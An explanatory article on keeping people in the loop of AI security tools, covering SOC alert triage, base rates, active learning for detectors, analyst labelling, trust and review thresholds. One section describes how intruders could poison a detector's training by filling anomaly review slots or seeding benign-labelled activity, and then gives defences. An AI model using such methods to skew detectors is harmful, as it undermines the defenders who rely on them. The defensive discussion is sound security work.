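# Human-in-the-loop decisions in AI security systems: how people teach, check and answer for them

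## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop of an AI security system?

Human-in-the-loop security means building AI security tools so that a person takes part in their decisions. These everyday decisions include whether an alert points to an attack, whether an email is phishing (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or money), whether to block an account, and whether an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) may run a command. There are too many such decisions for any staff to handle, so software makes many of them alone. People stay involved in two ways. They correct the model so that it judges later cases better, and they decide cases that their organisation does not want to leave to software. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both roles, which are easy to confuse.

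One night, a laptop in a firm's accounts department runs a script that downloads a program from an address no machine in the firm has contacted before. Monitoring software on the laptop records the download and raises an alert because the record matches a detection rule. The alert goes to the firm's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the firm's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst begins with alert triage, which means separating harmless alerts from those that need investigation or action. She checks whose laptop it is, whether the IT department was installing software that night, and whether the same alert has come up before. If an administrator's update explains the download, she closes the alert. If nothing explains it, she passes the alert to a more senior colleague, who works out what the program did, cuts the laptop off from the network and resets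 the user's passwords.

SOCs commonly divide this work by seniority, which affects what a person in the loop can do. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes three tiers: Tier 1 analysts, often junior, do the first triage; Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates; and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and proactively look for threats. The first person to see an attack often isn't allowed to stop it, because Tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act on a suspicious event and can only escalate it (*Ask Me Anything*, 2017).

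Triage can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the detector or the analyst classes a harmless event as an attack, which leads to an unnecessary investigation and may leave an employee without a laptop. In a missed attack, the detector or the analyst classes an attack as harmless, and the intruder stays inside. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, separate detection, which generates alerts, from screening, which starts from existing alerts. The quality of detection limits the quality of screening, because even a careful analyst cannot triage an alert that the detector never raised.

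### Why most alerts are false

The analysts' workload depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are attacks. Suppose that a firm's systems record 100,000 events in a day and that 10 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It raises 9 true alerts and misses 1 attack. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless events, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. The analysts receive about 1,009 alerts, and the probability that any one of them is real is

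P(attack | alert) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009,

or a little under 1%.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% thus fills a queue in which 99% of the alerts are false. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, while the 99% is the share of the analyst's alerts that are false. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which up to 99% of SOC alerts are false positives, and elsewhere gives figures of 80% and 90%. Even a fairly good detector produces shares this high when attacks are rare.

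Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy, and they regard it as a primary cause of alert fatigue two decades later. They also cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. In the invented example, attacks made up 0.01% of events rather than alerts, so real attacks were roughly ninety times rarer among the SOC's alerts than among the example's.

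Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all 10 attacks would still produce about 1,010 alerts. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the queue shrinks to about 109 alerts, 9 of them real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 11,000.

*Cyber-Informed Machine Learning*, a post by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the analyst time for each investigated alert at 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, the 1,009 alerts from one day's events take 252 to 336 hours, or 32 to 42 eight-hour shifts. The SOC therefore spends 28 to 37 hours for every real alert.

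The time per alert is the least certain number here, since the Institute offers it as an illustration, not a measurement. A user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, which is close to the Institute's figure. But *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. Those values come from operational experience because there is no standard way to measure analyst effort. Most industry figures record how long an alert stays open, not how long someone works on it. Even at 10 minutes per alert, the example requires 168 hours of analyst time a day.

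No security operations centre has enough analysts to review every alert by hand. The Software Engineering Institute's post puts a large organisation's intake at about 200,000 alerts a day, which would take 50,000 hours to review at 15 minutes each, so software has to discard most of them before anyone looks. Much of the rest gets no attention either. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or skim by severity score. When a firm lets an AI system close alerts, some of those alerts would otherwise have received careful human judgement, while others would have been skimmed or ignored.

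### Four functions, and where the person stands

In this work, software can acquire information, analyse it, decide what to do, and act on the decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 proposed similar classes of functions, ranging from information to decisions and actions. A firm can automate each function to a different degree. Most firms automated the first long ago, so their staff don't have to read raw event logs by hand.

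The three common positions of the person differ mainly in the last two functions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a decision until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and nobody follows the single case. For the laptop, the designs look like this:

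| Function | The laptop case | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Record the download, collect related logs | Software | Software | Software |
| Analyse | Estimate whether it is an attack | Software, and the analyst checks | Software, and the analyst can look | Software |
| Decide | Choose whether to isolate the laptop | Analyst | Software, and the analyst can overrule it | Software |
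| Act | Cut the laptop off | Software, after approval | Software at once, and the analyst can undo it | Software at once |

One product can occupy all three positions in the same hour. It might request approval before isolating a server, isolate a laptop under supervision, and close a familiar false alarm with nobody watching. The middle position also depends on whether a person can correct a mistake in time. An analyst can reconnect a laptop within minutes, but she cannot call back data that left the network while the system wrongly treated an alert as harmless.

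Mohsin and colleagues compress these positions into a single scale. Their framework has five levels, from manual operation (Level 0) to full autonomy (Level 4), which they adapted from the levels of driving automation for cars. It computes autonomy *A* from the complexity *C* of a task, its risk *R*, and the trust *T* that analysts have in the system, each between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

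Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and human involvement is H = 1 − A. With C = 0.6, R = 0.8, T = 0.5 and both weights at 0.5, autonomy is 0.65 and human involvement is 0.35. Human involvement sensibly increases with risk. But when T reaches 1, A equals 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted system could shut down a hospital's servers with no human involvement. H also doesn't show which functions the person keeps. An H of 0.35 could equally describe an analyst who approves every isolation without seeing the evidence or one who studies the evidence but has no veto.

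Current products let staff choose the position case by case. Elastic, a vendor of security software, describes a workflow in which an engineer or SOC manager picks the detection rules to include and sets a confidence threshold for closing alerts automatically. When an alert fires, the workflow collects related alerts and the history of earlier resolutions, then attaches a classification with its confidence and rationale. Alerts above the threshold close automatically, so the person's contribution is the threshold set in advance. Practice varies across the industry. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by another vendor, 57% of AI users still required a human to review every verdict before closure, and 40% had senior analysts check a sample (respondents could evidently give more than one answer). Many SOCs may not have settled the question. According to Elastic's page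 on the *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of SOCs use AI tools and only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### The learning loop and the decision loop

In the decision loop described so far, an analyst's action determines what happens to the alert in front of her, while in the learning loop it changes the model. *Cyber-Informed Machine Learning* gives the typical example of an analyst who wants to tell an anomaly detector to stop alerting on a certain type of log because it is benign. Interactive machine learning lets people make such changes in short, repeated rounds, correcting the model and then responding to its new output with further corrections. In active learning, one form of interactive machine learning, the model selects the cases that people label. Albanese and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious version for SOCs, in which agents built on large language models, the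 technology behind chatbots, learn analysts' unwritten know-how and gradually get better at triage and incident response.

One action can be part of both loops. When an analyst closes an alert as harmless, she settles the case and may also produce a training example. Her decision takes effect immediately, but the training example affects only later alerts. Her correction on Monday improves how the model treats Tuesday's alerts, but does nothing for an alert that the model closed by itself on Monday morning.

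In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues build their case on the difference between controlling a system and being informed about it. They go back to a 1978 drawing by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks of the control of undersea vehicles. In it, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A human operator sits on an extension of that circuit and has real control over what the machine does next. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing her, without expecting her to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that AI decision systems resemble neither the drawing nor any other loop, because information comes in from many places and the outcome does not routinely return to those places. The phrase then reassures people that someone has control, when that person may only receive information. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

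They accept only the learning loop as a real loop, and add that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. A deployed system applies a model that has already been trained. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to find out whether it refers to training or to decisions and, if to decisions, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect.

The paper's argument is conceptual. It does not measure how often vendors mislead in this way, and it leaves surveys and observation of people at work to future research. One of its premises also fits security poorly. When an analyst isolates a laptop, the laptop's logs change, and the detectors read those logs, so a SOC has something like the return path of the 1978 drawing. But the distinction between learning and deciding does not depend on that premise, and it holds up well when applied to a real system.

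*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents software that learns from analysts' triage decisions, predicts the decision on each new alert, and closes the alerts it predicts to be benign. It cut the number of alerts that analysts saw by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. In security, Wilson and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they hold that systems which learn from people's feedback are nowhere near deployment where the consequences are serious. AACT has humans in the loop in the sense that it learns from their decisions. Analysts also decide on the alerts that still reach the queue, but the software closes the others without a human decision.

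In the earlier example, a 61% cut removes about 615 of the 1,009 alerts and reduces the work to between 98 and 131 hours. If the software also closed 1.36% of the real alerts (an assumption, since the published rate comes from a different mix of cases), the SOC would lose one real alert about every eight days, while the detector in the example misses an attack every day. A firm could reasonably accept that trade, but it could not claim that its analysts oversee the closures. Spot checks would do little to change that, because only about one closed alert in 5,000 would be real. An analyst who re-examined 50 random closures a day would need at least 12 hours to do it and would find a real alert every hundred days or so.

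Requiring a person to approve each closure puts the analyst back in the decision loop in the strict sense, but whether she has any influence depends on how much time she has. Approving all 1,009 alerts at one minute each takes 17 hours, while investigating them would take at least 252. In one minute she can do little more than read the software's verdict and agree with it. Following an automated judgement without enough checking is usually called automation bias, and a queue in which 99 of every 100 alerts are false encourages it every day. Wilson and colleagues say designers should specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. A Tier 1 analyst who sees a one-line summary and has no authority to isolate a machine is formally in the loop, but her approval is a very weak safeguard.

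## How do analysts teach a detector, and what can go wrong?

An analyst's label doesn't change the detector until someone retrains it, and interactive machine learning makes retraining routine. In each round, a model scores a pool of unlabelled cases, a selection rule picks a few, and an analyst labels them. The software then retrains the model on every label collected so far, and the new model scores the pool again. The pool may hold thousands of cases while the analyst has time to label only 50, so the selection rule largely determines what the model learns.

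### One round with five alerts

Suppose the pool holds five alerts. For each alert, the model estimates p, the probability that it is an attack. A second, simpler model estimates how often such an event occurs in the firm. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that frequency, so rare events score high.

| Alert | p | Distance from 0.5 | Frequency of such events | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
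| A. A laptop installs a routine update | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| B. An administrator's account downloads a file with a built-in Windows tool | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| C. An employee logs in from a new country | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| D. A printer sends data to a server abroad | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| E. A laptop runs a file that matches known malware | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

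Uncertainty sampling chooses the case whose estimated attack probability is nearest 0.5:

x* = argmin |p(x) − 0.5|

Here that is alert B, then C. Labels for A and E would probably teach the model little, since it already puts both where an analyst would. Anomaly sampling chooses D. The model gives D a low attack probability, but that estimate deserves little confidence because the training data contained hardly any printers that behaved like this one.

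Suppose the analyst has time to label two alerts and receives B and D, one chosen by each rule. She finds that the administrator was doing planned maintenance, so she labels B harmless. She also finds that an intruder controls the printer, so she labels D an attack. After retraining, the model might score downloads like B at 0.15, traffic like the printer's at 0.90, and the foreign login at 0.55. The login is now the unlabelled alert closest to 0.5, so the next round starts with it.

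Detectors that distinguish several kinds of attack need a more general rule. They choose the case with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With only two classes, the gap is |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|, which is smallest at p = 0.5, so the general rule reduces to the simple one. Both rules choose cases for training. Choosing which cases a person should decide is a separate problem, called learning to defer.

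### Active learning in intrusion detection

Almgren and Jonsson applied uncertainty sampling to intrusion detection in 2004. In 2016, Veeramachaneni and colleagues introduced AI², which starts from anomalies instead. According to *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziai, 2019), AI² finds anomalous data points with methods that need no labels, an analyst labels them, and the system then predicts attacks with a mixture of models, some trained on the analyst's labels and some not. In 2017, Beaugnon and colleagues introduced ILAB, another active-learning method for intrusion detection.

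*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) combines the two selection rules in a detector called LOLAL. It detects intruders who use programs already on the victim's computer so that antivirus software finds no malicious file. For example, certutil is a Windows tool for managing certificates, but it can also download files. Administrators use the same tools every day, so fixed rules raise many false alarms. LOLAL converts each command, together with the command that launched it, into a list of numbers. It then estimates the probability that the command belongs to each of six classes: benign use, and malicious use of each of five Windows tools. It fills the analyst's list by taking the most uncertain command in each class, then the most anomalous in each class, and repeating.

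Most of the evaluation replayed labels that experts had given earlier. From 1,987 labelled commands, the researchers gave the model 10 to start with and five more in each round, as if an analyst had answered correctly every time. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) and recall R (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

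F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Selection rule | F1 after 50 requested labels | After 75 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and anomalous commands (LOLAL) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain only | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Anomalous only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

After 50 labels, random choice did slightly better than either rule alone, and only the two rules combined clearly beat random choice. The combination reached an F1 of 0.8 with 30 labels, while anomaly sampling needed 55. After 30 rounds, or 160 labels in all, precision was at least 0.97 for four of the five attack classes and 0.88 for the fifth.

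Ziai got a much better result from uncertainty sampling alone. His models started with 1,000 random records from KDD Cup 1999, a public dataset of network connections, and could then receive up to 100 labels. With his best type of model, 10 labels chosen by uncertainty raised the average F1 from 0.90 to 0.98, while 10 random labels raised it only to 0.91. In a separate comparison, labeling the most anomalous records brought no clear improvement. The larger starting set probably explains much of the difference from LOLAL, because a model trained on 10 commands produces such rough probabilities that a value near 0.5 may mean very little.

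Uncertainty sampling also did worse in Ziai's tests when the attack was rare. Scans with Nmap, a tool for mapping networks, made up about 0.24% of one of his datasets, so 1,000 random records would contain two or three. The early model gave too little weight to the number of bytes sent, the feature a fully trained model relied on most. The cases it scored as uncertain had little to do with that feature, so labeling them did not correct the mistake.

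In Ziai's experiment, the dataset's existing labels stood in for an analyst's answers. Researchers often get such labels by running attacks on a controlled network, where they know which traffic is malicious. Guerra, Catania and Veas (2021), in *Datasets are not Enough*, point out that this traffic misses much of how real networks behave, and that labelled datasets go out of date quickly as attacks change. Replaying existing labels also leaves out the times when a real analyst would rush a label or lack the information to give one.

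Ongun and colleagues ran one trial with a working security expert. They trained the model on all 1,987 labelled commands and gave the expert 25 uncertain and 25 anomalous commands in each of three rounds. The expert confirmed 58% of the model's malicious verdicts in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. For uncertain commands, the figure rose steadily from 60% to 82%, while for anomalous commands it went from 56% to 50% to 65%. The separate figures for uncertain and anomalous commands are each based on at most 25 commands a round, so chance alone could easily move them by 10 percentage points. The trial shows that an expert can work with the method, but it did not include a comparison with randomly chosen commands, so the evidence that the method saves labels comes from the replays.

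The replays also contained a far higher share of malicious commands, 77%, than a SOC's daily intake. In a separate test on the same commands, a classifier caught 96% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2%. At the earlier example's base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 200 of its alarms would be real. LOLAL works on commands that simple rules have already flagged, so its precision should be higher than that, but it would still be far below the precision in the experiment.

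### When the right answer changes

All these experiments assume that the correct label for an alert stays the same, but in a working SOC it may change. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a known sign of attack that analysts had to escalate until the firm blocked it at the edge of the network. After that, they could dismiss alerts about it. A model that retains every old label will keep escalating them.

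REFINE, developed at Baidu and East China Normal University, leaves the underlying model as it is. A large language model triages the alerts by following a written set of instructions, called a skill, and feedback changes the instructions. The language model first studies 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and drafts the skill. It triages alerts under that draft, and the software collects mistakes in batches of five. Threats that the skill wrongly closed come first, then harmless alerts that it wrongly escalated. A language model reads the reasoning behind the mistakes and rewrites the skill. From all the versions S, REFINE keeps the one that solves

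maximise Accuracy(S) subject to Recall(S) = 1

so it rejects any version that misses a single threat among the 100 alerts, however much work that version would save. If no version passes, every alert goes to a person.

One run on alerts about Windows credential theft shows the effect of the constraint. The first skill escalated almost everything, so it had perfect recall but 56% accuracy. A rewrite that exempted trusted software raised accuracy to 86% but missed two of the eight threats. Several versions later, a skill with a narrower exemption reached 91% accuracy and caught all eight.

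The feedback consisted of real analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts at a large company. Chen and colleagues tested the skills offline on stored records, using 150 later alerts in each of four scenarios. The skills caught every threat in three scenarios. In the fourth, which covered suspicious processes on computers, recall fell to 81%, with about 12 of 60 threats missed. One of the perfect scores is based on only five threats, and a detector that catches 55% of such attacks would catch all five about one time in 20.

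The credential alerts also show how quickly a standard can become outdated. Average accuracy fell from 91% on the earlier alerts to 54% on the later ones, because nearly nine in ten of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the training records. The skill escalated about half of those alerts. Escalating a harmless alert is safer than dismissing a real threat, but it hands much of the work back to the analysts.

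Recall in this study means agreement with the analysts' decisions, so if they dismissed a real intrusion, a skill that also dismisses it is scored as correct. Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent labels as differences in an organisation's standards, which makes sense for asset priorities but less sense for an overlooked attack. They propose rebuilding the skill from recent records whenever accuracy drops or a spot check finds a missed threat, but their experiments cover only one cycle, in which the system learns once and then handles later alerts.

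### Learning what analysts look up

An analyst's verdict records what she concluded, but not how she reached it. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that learns from the steps leading to the verdict. It needs a trace of each past investigation, which is a sequence of states and actions ending with the analyst's classification. A state consists of the alert's initial features and a record of which kinds of context she has already opened. An action opens another kind, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic. Imitation learning then fits a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each state, to reproduce the analysts' recorded choices. On a new alert, the policy suggests which kind of context to open next.

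Generative adversarial imitation learning, the best of the methods tested, trains two models against each other. One generates sequences of look-ups, and the other classifies sequences as generated or recorded. Training moves the first model towards sequences that the second cannot distinguish from recorded ones.

Labelled SOC data is scarce and experts are hard to recruit, so the traces came from software agents rather than human analysts. Singh and colleagues trained these agents by trial and reward to classify events from two public datasets, HIKARI-2021 and UNSW-NB15. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, how confident the agent was and how many kinds of context it had used. ContextBuddy learned from these agents and then assisted them on new events, where their F1 scores rose by 2.5% on HIKARI-2021 and 9% on UNSW-NB15. The method can therefore recover a useful strategy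 from traces that contain one. However, people may be less consistent than agents that all pursue the same reward. A small user study tested the suggestions on non-experts, but those suggestions still came from simulated investigations. An assistant that imitates analysts would also copy their omissions. If a firm's analysts never check whether an account's owner is on leave, the assistant would not learn to suggest it.

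### Hard cases produce wrong labels

Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases near the model's decision boundary, many of which are also hard for people. LOLAL initially had trouble with msbuild, a Windows tool for building software, and so did the security experts, because the command alone does not always show what the user intended. Both Ziai and Ongun et al. assume in their experiments that the analyst's label is correct.

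When attacks are rare, even a modest error rate makes a large share of the "attack" labels wrong. Suppose analysts review 1,000 events, 60 of them attacks, and mislabel 5% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless events. They correctly label 57 attacks, but they also mark 47 of the 940 harmless events as attacks. Of the 104 "attack" labels that go into training, 45% are wrong.

Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, studied labelling under these conditions at a large financial company. The task was to spot employees who might be emailing confidential data outside the company. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw subject lines, attachment names, sizes and some details about the sender, but not the contents of the emails or attachments. An outside vendor had trained a model on the company's earlier manual labels, and 96% of the emails it flagged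 were false alarms. The researchers suspected that poor labels were partly to blame.

Ten working analysts took part. In each of eight rounds, each analyst labelled 20 emails: 14 that the model rated most likely to be anomalous, three whose ratings were uncertain and three chosen at random. The analysts also rated their confidence in every label from 0 to 10. Three taught one model each, two swapped models halfway through, and five taught a single model together. A separate team with access to the full emails prepared the test data, so the researchers could judge the resulting models by a more reliable standard than the analysts' own opinions.

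In the group of five, analysts' confidence tended to be lower on the uncertain emails than on the high-risk ones, and it varied much more. The analysts estimated that a round took 10 to 11 minutes, about half a minute per email, and rated their skill at the task at 4.6 out of 10 on average. They judged 16% of the models' top picks to be anomalous in the first round and 31% in the last. The trend was statistically significant, so the models were getting closer to the analysts' judgement, though the analysts still rejected more than two thirds of the top picks in the last round.

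Ziai suggests asking several analysts when labels are doubtful, but this did not clearly help in the email study. The five analysts who shared a model produced one that scored 0.72 on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The three who worked alone produced models that scored 0.73, 0.74 and 0.81. The study had only one group and three individuals, so these small gaps do not show that groups teach worse. The five also agreed with one another less as the rounds went on, but they never discussed their labels or learned which ones were right, so nothing brought their standards together. Chung and colleagues recommend training sessions in which analysts agree on how to label before their labels go into a model.

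They also recommend keeping the confidence ratings. For a label given with confidence c, they computed a score from 0 (harmless) to 10 (anomalous):

score = 10 − c, if the analyst chose "harmless"
score = (10 + c) / 2, rounded, if she chose "anomalous"

Models trained on these scores did better than models trained on plain yes-or-no labels, and the best one improved from 0.56 to 0.81. Part of that gain may not be real, because the researchers attribute it to more evenly balanced classes during the evaluation. The formula is also lopsided. An analyst who picks "harmless" with no confidence gives the email a 10, the same score it would get from a colleague who was certain that it was anomalous. A doubtful "harmless" should land near the middle of the scale.

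Recording analysts' doubt can still be useful. A model learns most from a label when it is uncertain and the analyst is not, so a system could estimate which cases analysts can settle and request labels only for those. For one analyst in the study, higher average confidence was correlated with larger improvements in the next model (0.83), but for the other models together the correlation was weak (0.24) and not significant. Confidence is thus a useful filter only for people who know when they are right. The analysts wanted more information, such as the sender's past activity and details of the attachments, which would directly address cases that are hard because evidence is missing.

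### Attacks that nobody labels

Suppose that 100 attacks occurred while the analysts reviewed their 1,000 events. The reviewed events included 60 of the attacks. Nobody opened the other 40, so the model never learns that they were attacks. If the software treats every unreviewed event as harmless, it even trains the model to ignore similar attacks. Recall is usually measured only on reviewed events, so a detector that catches all 60 reviewed attacks shows a recall of 100%, when its true recall may be only 60%.

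Further rounds won't necessarily help. Uncertainty sampling does not select an attack that the model scores close to 0, and anomaly sampling selects it only if it looks unusual. The pool may also be incomplete. For the trial with a live expert, Ongun and colleagues drew on 10,522 commands that rule-based methods had already picked out, so the expert could not see an attack that matched none of the rules, whichever sampling method was used.

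The remedy is to review some events at random, whatever their score. Chung and colleagues reserved three of every 20 labels for this. But such audits, like the spot checks on closed alerts, seldom find anything. If the firm recorded 100,000 events in the period, the 40 missed attacks are among 99,000 unreviewed events, and an audit of 1,000 of those would find none of the attacks about two times in three. A clean result would therefore prove little, because it would still be statistically compatible with a rate of about three attacks per 1,000 events, or nearly 300 in all.

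An auditor learns more from the same effort by checking some groups of events more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 5,000 of the unreviewed events scored just below the cut-off and include 30 of the 40 missed attacks. A random check of 500 would find three on average. Because the auditor checked a tenth of the group, multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 30. The other 10 attacks are among 94,000 low-scoring events, where it takes an average of 9,400 checks to find one. A firm still needs some audits there, since no other check covers attacks that the model rates as safe, but it may need to collect results for months to get a useful estimate.

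Chen and colleagues build audits into REFINE. Analysts check a sample of the alerts that the software has closed, and a single missed threat triggers a new round of learning. The audits can also supply independent verdicts for training new skills, though the paper does not discuss this use. Once the software closes alerts by itself, the record of a closed alert contains the software's decision but not an analyst's. Without verdicts from the audits, a new skill built from recent records would learn partly from the old skill's decisions.

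### Attackers can influence the training data

Some of a security detector's training data comes from people who want it to fail. An intruder who cannot change the labels can still produce activity that may end up in the analyst's queue. Ongun and colleagues discuss two ways to exploit this. The intruder can produce unusual but harmless activity that fills the review slots reserved for anomalies, so that the real attack goes unreviewed. The intruder can also produce activity that analysts label as benign, which can shift what the model classifies as normal.

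LOLAL's developers consider large-scale manipulation of the training data infeasible in their setting. In the research they cite, attackers control 10 to 20% of the training data to degrade a model generally, and about 1% to plant a specific weakness. LOLAL's data comes from millions of computers, and any one intruder could control only a few of them. The logging software runs in a protected part of the operating system, and the labelling takes place on servers the intruder can't reach. The developers also expect that analysts who investigate a machine because of its strange commands will probably discover the intruder.

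That argument is stronger for the raw data than for the labels. Active learning trains on a small set of cases chosen because they are odd or ambiguous, so activity designed to look odd can make up a far larger share of the labels than of the events. If there are only 160 labels, 1% is fewer than two. A single firm that trains a detector on its own network also lacks the protection of millions of other machines. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has manipulated REFINE's alerts or labels, and Ongun and colleagues leave a detailed study of attacks on LOLAL to future work.

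To protect a detector's training, a firm can limit how many training cases come from one machine or account, and record who gave each label so that it can remove bad ones later. It can also require a second analyst to confirm any label that would suppress a whole class of alerts. The most useful precaution is to keep a set of verified attacks out of training and refuse to deploy a new model that misses attacks the old one caught, a test that also catches honest labelling mistakes.

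### What giving feedback does to trust

Teaching a system may also change how much the teacher trusts it. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had people review images in which a simulated AI system had marked human faces. Some participants corrected its mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed it was learning from them. They trusted the system less than participants who made no such corrections, and underestimated its accuracy, whether that accuracy improved, stayed the same or got worse.

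In July 2026, the same researchers qualified that finding in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They first separated the act of correcting from the belief that the system learns. In this experiment, 107 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a system that was always 80% accurate. Half of the conditions required participants to fix the boxes, and the other half only to mark each result as right or wrong. Within each half, the researchers told only some participants that the system would update between rounds, though it never did for anyone.

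The belief in updates had no significant effect on any measure. People who fixed the boxes thought that the system had changed more for the worse than the others did. The researchers counted neither the difference in estimated accuracy (p = 0.050) nor the difference in trust as significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both is therefore stronger than this experiment supports. The experiment is also not an independent repeat of the 2020 study, because two of its four conditions reuse the earlier data. Estimated accuracy declined from the first round to the third in every condition, although the system stayed the same.

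Two further experiments replaced the faces with passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had contributed most to its answer. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among either the 144 online workers in one experiment or the 94 computer science students in the other. In both experiments, participants thought the system became more accurate over time, but its accuracy stayed at 80%.

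Honeycutt and colleagues think the type of feedback explains the contrast. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so the person only corrects errors. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, and people may feel that they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the tasks also differed in other ways and only the text system explained its answers. The evidence is indirect for SOCs because none of the participants handled security alerts, all of them had to give whatever feedback their condition required, and the system never actually learned.

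Active learning adds a reason for distrust that these experiments did not include, because its selection rule deliberately shows analysts the model's weakest cases. In LOLAL's live trial, the expert confirmed only 58% of the malicious verdicts in the first round, while a similar classifier had reached 96% precision on the full labelled set. Analysts who judge the detector by the cases they are given to label will think it worse than it is. The analysts in the email study had better grounds for their doubts. They rated their trust in the model at 4.2 out of 10, and most of the emails they labelled were the ones it rated most suspicious, so they were rejecting its best guesses. A SOC can help its analysts tell these two situations apart by showing them the detector's results on randomly audited cases, which are no harder than usual.

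## How does a system choose the cases a person sees?

Uncertainty sampling picks alerts whose labels should help train the model, but those alerts may not be worth an analyst's time when the goal is to decide what to do about them. Choosing alerts for that purpose should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how often the analyst would make it.

### Dismiss, block or review

Suppose a system can dismiss an alert, block the activity at once, or send the alert to an analyst. (The same arithmetic applies to filters that hide emails the AI judged harmless and to approval prompts for AI agents.) Let p be the probability of an attack. A missed attack costs 1,000, a false alarm that blocks harmless activity costs 50, and a review costs 5. If the analyst is always right, the expected costs are:

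dismiss: 1,000p
block: 50(1 − p)
review: 5

Dismissing a case costs less than reviewing it when 1,000p < 5, or p < 0.005. Blocking costs less than reviewing when 50(1 − p) < 5, or p > 0.9. The system should send everything between those values to the analyst. Without an analyst, it should switch from dismissing to blocking where 1,000p = 50(1 − p), at p ≈ 0.048. Both automatic choices cost about 48 at that point, and one of them costs less at any other p, so a review saves the most there.

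Now suppose the analyst misses 10% of attacks but still raises no false alarms. A review then costs 5 plus a tenth of the cost of a missed attack, weighted by p:

review: 5 + 0.1 × 1,000p = 5 + 100p

The review band starts where 1,000p = 5 + 100p, which gives p = 5/900 ≈ 0.0056. It ends where 50(1 − p) = 5 + 100p, which gives p = 45/150 = 0.3.

| Probability of attack | Dismiss | Block | Review, perfect analyst | Review, analyst misses 10% |
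|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2 | 49.9 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 2.5 | 5 | 100 |

The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Sending more alerts to humans therefore helps when the software would otherwise dismiss an alert at p = 0.02, but not when it would otherwise block one at p = 0.6. Out of 100 alerts at p = 0.6, the analyst would let six attacks through, which would do more harm than the 40 false alarms she would prevent. A firm that requires human approval for every block could end up less secure.

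The upper end of the band also rises with the damage a wrong block does. If blocking a hospital server by mistake does 500 units of damage instead of 50, the same analyst should review alerts up to p = 0.825. Delay lowers the upper end. If an attack does another 50 units of damage while its alert waits in the queue, the band ends at p = 0.45 even for a perfect analyst.

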